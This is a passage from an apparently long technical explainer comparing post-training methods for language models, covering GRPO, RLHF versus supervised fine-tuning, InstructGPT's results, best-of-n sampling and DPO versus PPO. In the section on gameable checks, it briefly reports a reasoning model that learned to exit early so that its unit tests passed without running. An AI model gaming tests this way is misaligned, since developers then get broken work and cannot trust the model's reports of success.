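If one response in four is correct, it has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong response has −0.58. The update then looks like SFT on the model's own responses, except that it makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. On school mathematics questions and a number puzzle called Countdown, this kind of supervised training performed about as well as GRPO. The derivation leaves out the clip and the KL penalty, and both methods still need fresh responses and a way to check which are correct. The equivalence is therefore more useful as an explanation of what this version of reinforcement learning does than as a reason to abandon it.

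The same paper disputes DeepSeek's claim that R1-Zero wrote longer responses because it was learning to spend more time thinking. GRPO, in the form that Samineni and colleagues analyse, divides a response's advantage by its length, so long wrong responses are penalised less per token than short ones. In the example above, the push per token is −0.0058 for a wrong response of 100 tokens but only −0.0014 for one of 400. But short correct responses also receive a stronger push per token than long ones, so the division by length doesn't by itself determine whether responses will grow.

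### When a check can be gamed

A program can apply a check perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. For example, if it checks only the final answer, a model that reaches the right number through invalid reasoning gets the full reward.

Tests of computer code can have loopholes too. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. A bug let its code exit before all the unit tests had run and still earn the reward, and the model began doing this across its training tasks. Once developers find such a bug, they can usually fix it by changing a few lines, but an error in a reward model is spread across a large network and may take new comparisons to correct.

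### Combining checks and preferences

Recent training recipes often use both kinds of reward because a chatbot has to solve equations as well as write tactful emails. The order varies. DeepSeek added preference rewards in R1's last stage, whereas Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade recipe, also from 2025, began reinforcement learning with RLHF before moving on to areas such as mathematics and code.

Developers can also combine the rewards in a single stage by choosing which source supplies the reward for each prompt. Suppose a check gives four answers to an equation 0, 0, 0 and 1, while a reward model gives four emails 3.1, 3.4, 3.5 and 4.0. GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so the emails gain nothing from their higher scores. If a single prompt needs both kinds of reward, the developers have to decide how much each should count. A correct solution with a rude explanation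 might earn 1 from the check and −0.5 from the reward model, and the developers can't calculate whether it should rank above a polite solution that is wrong.

Many tasks fall between the two. Karpathy included rewriting Java code in Python among the tasks without an obvious objective reward. Unit tests can check whether the new program produces the same results as the old one, but not whether another programmer will find it easy to read. For a joke or a condolence letter, a program can check little beyond length and format. Developers can break some of these tasks into checklists for an AI judge, but the judge's answers are still opinions, and a policy can learn to exploit them as it can a reward model.

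## How does RLHF differ from imitating human examples?

SFT takes a response that somebody has already written and makes each of its tokens more probable. RLHF has the model write its own response, then makes that response more or less probable depending on its score. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write both as losses to minimise, and the two look much alike:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\text{examples}}\big[\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big] \qquad\qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

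In SFT, the response *y* comes from a set of examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy π generates it, and its advantage *A* can be negative.

Suppose a model is explaining why the sky is blue and has written "Air molecules". It calculates a raw number for each possible next word and converts these numbers into probabilities. Training pushes the numbers up or down. The example response continues with "scatter", so SFT pushes that word up and all the others down. A reward model would give the finished response 1 if the next word is "scatter" or "deflect", which mean much the same here, and −1 if it is "absorb", which makes the explanation wrong. The last column averages over many sampled responses:

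| Next word | Probability | Push from SFT | Push from RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| scatter | 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| deflect | 0.3 | −0.30 | +0.12 |
| absorb | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.32 |

SFT lowers the probability of "deflect" more than that of "absorb", because neither word matches the example and "deflect" was more likely to begin with. Enough examples will correct this, since some writers will use "deflect" and careful ones will never use "absorb". But SFT can learn that "absorb" is wrong only from its absence in the examples. Stiennon and colleagues criticize the training objective used in imitation generally for treating an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error.

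Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes every example more probable, including the bad ones. If one writer in ten gives a vague explanation, a model that fits the examples perfectly will be vague one time in ten. A reward model can give vague explanations a low score, so RLHF can produce a policy that writes better than the average person who supplied examples. The policy could even beat the best of them, if it sometimes writes a better response than any of them could and raters recognise it.

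### Errors that build on each other

During SFT, the model always predicts the next token of a text that a person wrote. When somebody uses the model, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose it begins an answer with "The sky is blue because it reflects". The word "reflects" makes "the sea" the most natural continuation, which completes a false explanation. A careful rater would never have written that opening, so the examples don't show the model how to recover from it.

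Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers. In a 100-token response, it will write an average of 4.9 tokens after going wrong, counting the mistake itself. In a 200-token response, the average is 18.8, almost four times as many. Researchers who train robots by imitation call this compounding error. If the model recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

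In RLHF, the policy trains on responses it writes itself. If one opens badly, it gets a low score, and the update makes that opening less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Stéphane Ross and others, which found that a program can do better by training on situations it gets itself into, even when the same expert supplies the right answers.

It is less clear how much learning to recover from mistakes matters for chatbots. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual argument for reinforcement learning over imitation relies on this kind of recovery, and that a language model can't delete a word it has already written. It can correct itself in the next sentence, but the response is still worse than one that needed no correction. The clearer benefit of reinforcement learning is that it can make the first mistake less likely.

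### What people preferred

InstructGPT allows a direct comparison, because OpenAI tested versions of GPT-3 with and without RLHF. Raters compared responses to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. The table shows how often they preferred the largest InstructGPT to other models of the same size, 175 billion parameters:

| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
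|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on raters' examples | 73% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on FLAN, a public dataset | 78% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on T0, another public dataset | 79% |

Raters also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. For these prompts, further training improved ratings more than a hundredfold increase in size did. GPT-3 was a weak baseline, though, because nobody had trained it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt that would get it to do so, and the best one closed much of the gap.

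The 73% figure is the fairest test of what RLHF adds to SFT. Ouyang and colleagues tried to make the SFT model a strong baseline by training it for 16 passes through the examples and using the reward model to choose the best version. But more human work went into InstructGPT. Raters wrote examples for about 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to another 33,000, and only InstructGPT learned from the rankings. The result shows that adding RLHF to SFT helped a lot, but not what would have happened if the raters had spent the ranking hours writing more examples instead.

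Most of the published comparisons also come from the same pool of contractors whose rankings trained the reward model, so InstructGPT might just have learned their tastes. To check this, the researchers hired a separate group of raters who had contributed nothing to training, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. This rules out the possibility that InstructGPT learned only the original contractors' tastes, but the new raters came from the same two firms, and the researchers call the test preliminary.

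In the earlier work on summaries, raters preferred a small RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones. Stiennon and colleagues also trained a larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, and asked raters to score summaries from 1 to 7. Raters gave the top score to 45% of this model's summaries, 23% of the human-written ones, and 20% of those from an SFT model of the same size.

Some of this advantage came from the RLHF model writing longer summaries. After the researchers adjusted for length, raters still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly five percentage points less than before. The adjustment also removed about a third of the RLHF model's lead over the SFT model. The human writers were Reddit users summarising their own posts, often in a hurry, so their summaries were easier to beat than a professional editor's would be.

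A model trained with RLHF can write better responses than the human examples, but it doesn't always. In one published sample, InstructGPT was asked for one positive and one negative trend from a news article about unemployment. The rater's example gave the fall in the jobless rate from 15% to 8.4%. InstructGPT wrote that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, although the article reported that they had slowed.

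### Facts and bias

OpenAI also asked raters to check for invented information in tasks such as summarising, where everything in the response should come from the prompt. Raters found some in 41% of GPT-3's responses and 21% of InstructGPT's. The GPT-3 model in this comparison had no further training, so SFT may account for part of the difference.

TruthfulQA separates the two better. It consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In the standard version, 25% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 27% after SFT and 69% for InstructGPT. SFT raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but mostly by making answers uninformative. With instructions to answer "I have no comment" unless certain, the SFT model scored 26% and InstructGPT 49% on true and informative answers, a narrower gap. Other AI models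 graded these answers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

InstructGPT did not improve on GPT-3 in tests of bias. The researchers gave the models pairs of sentences that differed in one detail, such as whether a mechanic was "he" or "she", and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between them, with an even split scoring 1 bit. On one set of pairs, Winogender, GPT-3 and InstructGPT both averaged 0.74, equivalent to a 79 to 21 split. The SFT model averaged 0.50, equivalent to about 89 to 11. When a prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT's splits became less even than GPT-3's. The measure shows how strongly a model favours one sentence but not which one, so a model that always chose the less stereotyped sentence would also score badly. Ouyang and colleagues say that the pattern of the bias is unclear.

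This is unsurprising given what raters were comparing. Anyone who reads the original can spot an invented fact in a summary, but a slight tendency to call mechanics "he" rarely shows up in a choice between two responses.

### What the models got worse at

The loss of ability after PPO, which OpenAI called an alignment tax, began before reinforcement learning. The researchers' benchmark results include the SFT model, which had already lost ground on several tests. These are the scores for the largest models when the prompt contained no worked examples:

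| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

On DROP, the SFT model had lost almost as much as the PPO model. On SQuAD and translation, most of the damage appeared only with PPO, and the pretraining term, which mixes ordinary text into reinforcement learning, repaired much of it. With that term, the RLHF model beat the SFT model on two of the four tests and trailed it slightly on the other two. (We can't simply subtract one column from the next, because PPO started from a different SFT model, one that had trained for only two passes and had some pretraining text mixed in.)

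A lower score also doesn't always mean that a model has lost the ability to do a task. With a few solved problems in the prompt, the SFT model scored 35.9 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.3. The SFT model could still do the task but needed to see what kind of answer was expected. The PPO model reached only 27.8 with the same kind of prompt, so it had lost some of the ability itself.

### Less variety, and better results on unfamiliar prompts

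If 60% of example writers give short explanations of the sky and 40% give long ones, an SFT model should learn to produce both in about those proportions. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty can instead almost eliminate whichever kind scores lower.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used models based on LLaMA 7B to generate 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. A third measure, which counted how often summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no real difference.

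RLHF also made summaries of different posts more alike. This effect was extreme in the garbled summaries of three unrelated Reddit posts, which had almost the same wording, but it was small here. The reward model alone didn't cause it, because using the same reward model to choose the best of 16 SFT summaries left the variety across posts about as high as before, or higher.

A stronger KL penalty made the summaries worse and *less* varied, even though it should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. The researchers did not find out why. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect variety differently depending on whether one measures the model's predictions for each token or its finished responses, so SFT can reduce variety too.

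A lack of variety matters most to people who want many ideas from one prompt, such as novelists looking for plots, while someone who wants one good summary may never notice it. The evidence is limited to short texts. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between models that followed general instructions, possibly because their measures work poorly on long responses.

In return, RLHF did better on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare each model's responses with reference responses. They tested the summarising models on news articles as well as Reddit posts, and the instruction-following models on two new sets of prompts. The RLHF models beat the SFT models on every set. But a model that starts ahead can stay ahead without adapting any better, so the researchers also measured how much each model's results fell when the prompts changed. The drop was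 about the same for both models on the news articles and on the easier set of new instructions, although on those instructions the RLHF model's lead over the SFT model grew by about 3.5 percentage points when GPT-4 compared the two directly. On the harder set, where each prompt contained several steps that built on one another, the RLHF model's results fell much less.

InstructGPT is an informal example of the same thing. Its training data was almost all English, yet it could write a short story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded to the same request with more story prompts. Asked for the story in Swedish, InstructGPT interpreted the request correctly but wrote mostly in English.

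Some theory supports the idea that what a policy learns will carry over to new prompts. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on the gap between results on the training data and on new data. The limit shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes a simple, linear reward model and training data that covers the relevant features. It doesn't compare RLHF with SFT, and the hardest of Kirk's tests deliberately used prompts unlike those in training.

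### Why not learn from the comparisons directly?

Part of RLHF's advantage over SFT comes from using comparisons. This doesn't explain why reinforcement learning is useful, because developers could train the policy on those comparisons directly. A reward model gets all its information about preferences from the comparisons and loses some of what they contain. Sampling new responses from the policy adds no human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that training directly on comparisons and training through a reward model produce the same policy if the policy and reward model can represent exactly the same preferences and training finds the best version of each.

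In practice, training on fresh samples from the policy can work better than training only on a fixed set of comparisons. In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. They compared two methods that started from the same SFT model and used the same human comparisons. The first trained the policy directly on the comparisons with DPO, which needs no separate reward model. The second trained a reward model on the comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, used the reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained the policy on these new pairs, again with DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method won about 10 to 12 percentage points more often, whether the researchers used all the human comparisons or only a fraction.

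The two methods used the same algorithm, settings and number of updates, so these can't explain the gap. The number of new samples doesn't seem to matter much either, since adding enough prompts to almost triple the training set barely helped.

Swamy and colleagues instead propose that judging an output is easier to learn than producing a good one. For example, judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A few comparisons between good and bad routes might be enough to teach a program the rule for judging them, but wouldn't show it which way to turn at most junctions. Once it has the rule, it can work out the turns by trial and error, without more human comparisons. Similarly, a reward model can learn what makes a summary good from a modest number of comparisons,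 and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that writes such summaries.

This argument is about what a neural network can learn from a limited number of comparisons, and it would apply even if an AI supplied every judgement. It is separate from the familiar point that people find it easier to judge a backflip than to perform one, which explains why comparisons take little effort to collect.

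Two results fit the explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best summary as one the same size as the policy, so judging summaries doesn't seem to require a large network. When the researchers forced the reward model to compute its score from the probabilities of individual tokens, as a policy would, it became worse at predicting preferences outside its training data.

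They also tested cases where the advantage should disappear. Two-word summaries should be about as easy to produce as to judge, and the extra round with fresh samples gained only about one percentage point. In another test, they replaced the judge with a version of ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one, and fresh samples gave no improvement. To predict that score, a reward model would need the human-written summary, and a model that had it could simply output it.

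These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the explanation. But they all involve summaries, and most use an AI judge. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the alternatives. They also expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the comparisons would then cover every junction in the maze.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

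A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much this happens with SFT and with reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of versions with different settings, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks.

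Scores on the old tasks hardly changed when the model learned the new one through reinforcement learning, but they fell when it learned through SFT. In mathematics, even a small improvement on the new task from SFT came with a sharp loss on the old ones.

Imitating examples can require a larger change to the model than reinforcement learning does. Suppose the answer to a question is 7, and the original model writes "7" 45% of the time, "seven" 5% of the time and something wrong the other 50%. Both correct forms earn the same reward. The closest policy that is always right keeps them in the same proportion, 90% to 10%, and its KL divergence from the original model is ln 2, or 0.69. If the SFT examples all use "seven", a model that copies them perfectly is equally accurate, but its divergence is ln 20, or 3.0.

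Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its original version because it can only reinforce responses that the model already gives. In the experiments, a model's divergence from its original version on the new task predicted how much it forgot, whichever method had trained it. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-sorting network and 71% in the language models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the small network was trained on the labels that required the least divergence. SFT on responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning itself.

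The source of the training text therefore seems to protect old abilities. A study published around the same time had instead attributed the protection to the push against wrong responses. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation with a version of reinforcement learning that only reinforces correct responses, and it also preserved old abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes most of the effect to on-policy data, meaning responses generated by the current model. SFT on responses from the original model caused severe forgetting. When the researchers generated new responses between rounds of SFT, the model forgot little or nothing and was at least about as accurate on the new task as after ordinary SFT. This takes less compute than generating new responses at every step.

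RLHF can still damage a model's old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues' results may not apply to it because they rewarded correct answers, not high scores from a model of human preferences. In InstructGPT, PPO without the pretraining term did much worse than SFT on reading comprehension and translation, even though it trained the model on its own responses and used a KL penalty. A likely reason is that changes in style and content keep raising the reward model's score, so the policy keeps changing, whereas a reward for correctness can't rise further once the model answers correctly. Nobody has tested this explanation on InstructGPT.

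### Could a thousand good examples be enough?

*LIMA*, a May 2023 paper by Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta and several universities, made a strong case that imitation can work well without RLHF. They trained a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without human comparisons of responses or reinforcement learning. People judged its responses to be at least as good as those of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a few examples to learn what a good response looks like.

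InstructGPT's results suggest that a small set of relevant examples can be worth more than a huge set of irrelevant ones. Models trained on about a million examples from either FLAN or T0, two public datasets, did slightly worse than one trained on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by raters. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the public datasets covered the wrong tasks. They consisted largely of tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and short questions, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted.

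But *LIMA* doesn't show that RLHF adds nothing, because its model and DaVinci003 had different pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the later training. A fairer test would apply RLHF to the LIMA model. In the InstructGPT and summary experiments, which started from related models, RLHF produced a large improvement over SFT. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged that their model was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often lead to a weak response.

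In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published later that month, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's responses. Hired raters thought the results were competitive with ChatGPT, but more specific tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the imitation data covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's style much more readily than its accuracy. A model trained with RLHF could also seem better than it is, because it learns from the same kind of human judgements.

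Developers have since continued to use both kinds of training, with larger sets of examples. R1's second round of SFT used 800,000 examples, many of them responses that DeepSeek had selected from a version of the model that had already finished a stage of reinforcement learning. Training on a model's best responses is still imitation, but developers use a score to choose those responses.

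## Can the same comparisons be used without reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is only one way to turn comparisons into better responses. Developers can also use a reward model to pick the best of several responses, or train the policy directly on the comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both are simpler than PPO, but whether they work as well depends a great deal on where the responses come from.

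### Choosing the best of several responses

Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* responses and keeps only the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. If a policy writes an excellent explanation of the sky 1% of the time, and the reward model always ranks it first, the best of 16 responses will be excellent about 15% of the time.

The chosen responses differ from the policy's usual ones, so they have a KL divergence from the policy. To calculate it, rank everything the policy might write by score, and let *u* be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of *n* responses is *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times as likely to fall at position *u* as a single response is. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses, for which ln *u* averages −1/*n*:

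$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 16 responses, the formula gives 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. It assumes that no two responses tie, and ties make the divergence smaller. Even 1,000 responses give only 5.9 nats, whereas the PPO policy that wrote the garbled fridge summaries had diverged by about 250 nats.

Selection uses this small divergence efficiently. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 responses averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and no policy with the same divergence could average more than 1.92.

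The results depend on the reward model used to choose the response. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tülu 2 13B, an open model that had been through SFT. Choosing among them with a 13-billion-parameter reward model raised Tülu's average on tests with long answers by 5.8 points, and choosing with a 70-billion-parameter one raised it by 10.3. When they used the same two reward models for PPO, the larger one improved the policy's average by only 0.6 points more than the smaller one did. The two averages cover different sets of tests, but the contrast suggests that selection benefits more from a good reward model than PPO does.

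The drawback is that each answer takes longer and costs more, because the model has to generate *n* responses instead of one. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does the extra sampling during training instead. Developers sample several responses to each training prompt, keep the best ones and train the policy to reproduce them, as in SFT. They can then sample from the improved policy and repeat. Meta trained the first four versions of Llama 2's chat model this way and added PPO only for the fifth.

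This kind of training makes the winners more likely but doesn't directly make the losers less likely. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call a direct push to make a response less likely a "negative gradient". Both PPO and DPO have one. In PPO, it makes responses with a negative advantage less likely.

### Training on the comparisons directly

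Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. They started from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which gives a policy for any set of scores, and solved it for the score instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x)$$

The first term is easy to calculate, but *Z* is a sum over every possible response. However, the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two scores, and *Z* is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the current policy π<sub>θ</sub> in place of π\* gives the probability that a rater prefers *y*<sub>*w*</sub> to *y*<sub>*l*</sub>:

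$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, as it is for a reward model. DPO therefore trains the policy as if it were a reward model whose score for a response is β times the change in that response's log-probability since training began.

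Suppose β is 0.1, the log-probability of the preferred response has risen by 2, and that of the other response has fallen by 1. The preferred response is now 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the other is 0.37 times as likely. Their scores are 0.2 and −0.1, a gap of 0.3, so:

$$P = \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574 \qquad\qquad L = -\ln 0.574 \approx 0.55$$

The policy predicts the rater's choice with a probability of 57.4%. To reduce the loss, training moves the weights in this direction:

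$$-\nabla_\theta L = \beta\,(1-P)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The DPO update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the other response down. As in reward model training, the factor 1 − *P*, which is 0.426 here, makes the push stronger for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this factor.

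DPO needs only the policy and the frozen reference model. For models with 7 billion parameters, these take 126 gigabytes of memory, compared with 252 for PPO by the same calculation. DPO also avoids the slow part of PPO, because the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training.

In the original paper, this simpler method also did slightly better. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

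*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out, however, that the formula for the best policy assumes optimisation over every possible policy. A real network can't represent them all, and any real dataset covers only a tiny share of possible responses.

### Why a preferred response can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected responses. Changes of −1 and −4 give the same loss as +2 and −1, even though in the first case the preferred response has become less likely since training began. This can happen when the two responses share much of their wording, because making the rejected response less likely also makes the shared words less likely.

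Some decline is to be expected if the reference model has already learned to imitate the preferred responses. Suppose the reference model gives each of two preferred responses a probability of 0.5, matching how often they appear in the data. If training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the average change in log-probability is:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx -0.51$$

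Any change to the policy would make this average negative, because the average equals minus the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that summaries improved at first as this average fell, and got worse only after it had fallen further. A declining probability is therefore not a fault in itself.

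What matters is which responses gain the probability that the preferred ones lose. Take the explanations of the sky again, and suppose the data contains one comparison, in which a rater preferred the clear explanation to the vague one. Nobody has judged the false one. These two policies have exactly the same DPO loss, because the clear explanation is ten times as likely as the vague one in both:

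| Policy | Clear | Vague | False | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Second policy | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 3.80 |

In RLHF, the KL penalty would be large for the second policy, because PPO calculates it on the policy's own responses, which mostly give the false explanation. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use a similar example to prove that every ideal solution of the reward-model route also minimises DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss has other solutions too.

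Training can reach the bad solutions that the flaw in the loss allows, at least in a simple experiment. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions, and probability moved to sequences that were not in the data. This happened with DPO and with two related methods, IPO and SLiC.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these win rates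 well.

With a weak penalty, most of the largest models performed best after training on a quarter of the comparisons, then got worse. The smallest model did worst, moving further from the reference model and declining almost immediately. Penalising length did not solve the problem, so the policies must have been exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

IPO was less prone to this decline. DPO's loss keeps shrinking as the gap between the two responses grows, so a single recorded choice always favours a larger gap. IPO's loss instead has a fixed target for the gap and penalises the policy for exceeding it.

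Developers can't rely on the training statistics to decide when to stop training. For DPO, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at predicting preferences had much connection with the quality of its summaries. As with PPO, somebody still has to judge new responses.

### DPO against PPO on the same comparisons

The original result in DPO's favour did not hold up in two larger comparisons. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B with each method on five sets of comparisons and averaged the results over 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Before this training, the model averaged 56.8:

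| Comparisons | Source of judgements | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Users | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's raters | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | AI feedback | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | AI feedback on separate qualities | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better every time, but by an average of only 0.7 points. It gained 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and lost 2.5 on truthfulness. The PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the gain there.

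The choice of comparisons made far more difference. DPO with UltraFeedback beat PPO with any of the other four sets. Across all 14 datasets tried with DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Larger datasets were not reliably better. HelpSteer, with about 9,000 comparisons, did as well as HH-RLHF, with 159,000. In both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, responses get separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, which are then averaged.

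PPO can also train on prompts for which nobody has compared responses, an advantage these figures leave out. When Ivison and colleagues used PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training portion of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy on the GSM8K test questions rose from 46% to 62%. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture did not help overall.

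Xu and colleagues found larger gaps. In a test of general helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, with the rest tied. In a separate safety test, DPO produced safe responses to 55% of prompts, compared with 99.5% for PPO. The model's earlier SFT data had differed considerably from the comparisons, and when the researchers first trained the model on safe responses from the comparison dataset, DPO's safe-response rate rose to 72%.

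The study also compared the methods on competitive programming, where unit tests supplied the judgements. On CodeContests, a set of difficult problems, a Code Llama model with 34 billion parameters solved 15.2% after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none and often wrote meaningless code. This failure shows little about human preferences because the feedback came from tests.

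PPO also needed careful tuning. With a small batch and basic settings, it reduced the same model's success on introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference model raised success to 44.4%. A developer without time for this tuning might well get better results from DPO.

### Between DPO and PPO

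PPO and DPO differ in both their update rule and their training data, so comparing them tests two changes at once. PPO trains on new responses from the current policy, whereas basic DPO uses a fixed set, often generated by other models. As DPO training continues, the policy's responses may no longer resemble those in the set.

Online DPO keeps DPO's loss but replaces the data. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become a new pair. Developers update the policy on these pairs, then sample again. If four responses score 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 2.0, the new pair consists of the responses that scored 0.2 and 2.0, and the other two go unused.

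This method needs a reward model, which basic DPO does not, but it doesn't need a value network. The guide says that it avoids a mismatch between the training data and the policy's responses. However, the reward model still learned from older comparisons, so its own training data can differ from the responses it now scores.

A compromise that takes less work is to generate new responses only occasionally, as Meta did in its six rounds for Llama 3. Xu and colleagues tried this in their safety test, starting from the model with the additional SFT. After four rounds, 99.9% of responses were safe, about the same as with PPO. But they were still much less helpful than PPO's, according to an automatic evaluation.

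Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 place DPO at different points, and some leave it out:

| Recipe | Order of training after pretraining |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT, GRPO, SFT, GRPO |
| Llama 4 (2025) | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| OffSeeker (2026) | SFT, DPO |

Meta described its final DPO stage for Llama 4 as lightweight, and used it to fix remaining problems with response quality. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI used DPO to prepare the model for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the same order as in its earlier Tülu 3.

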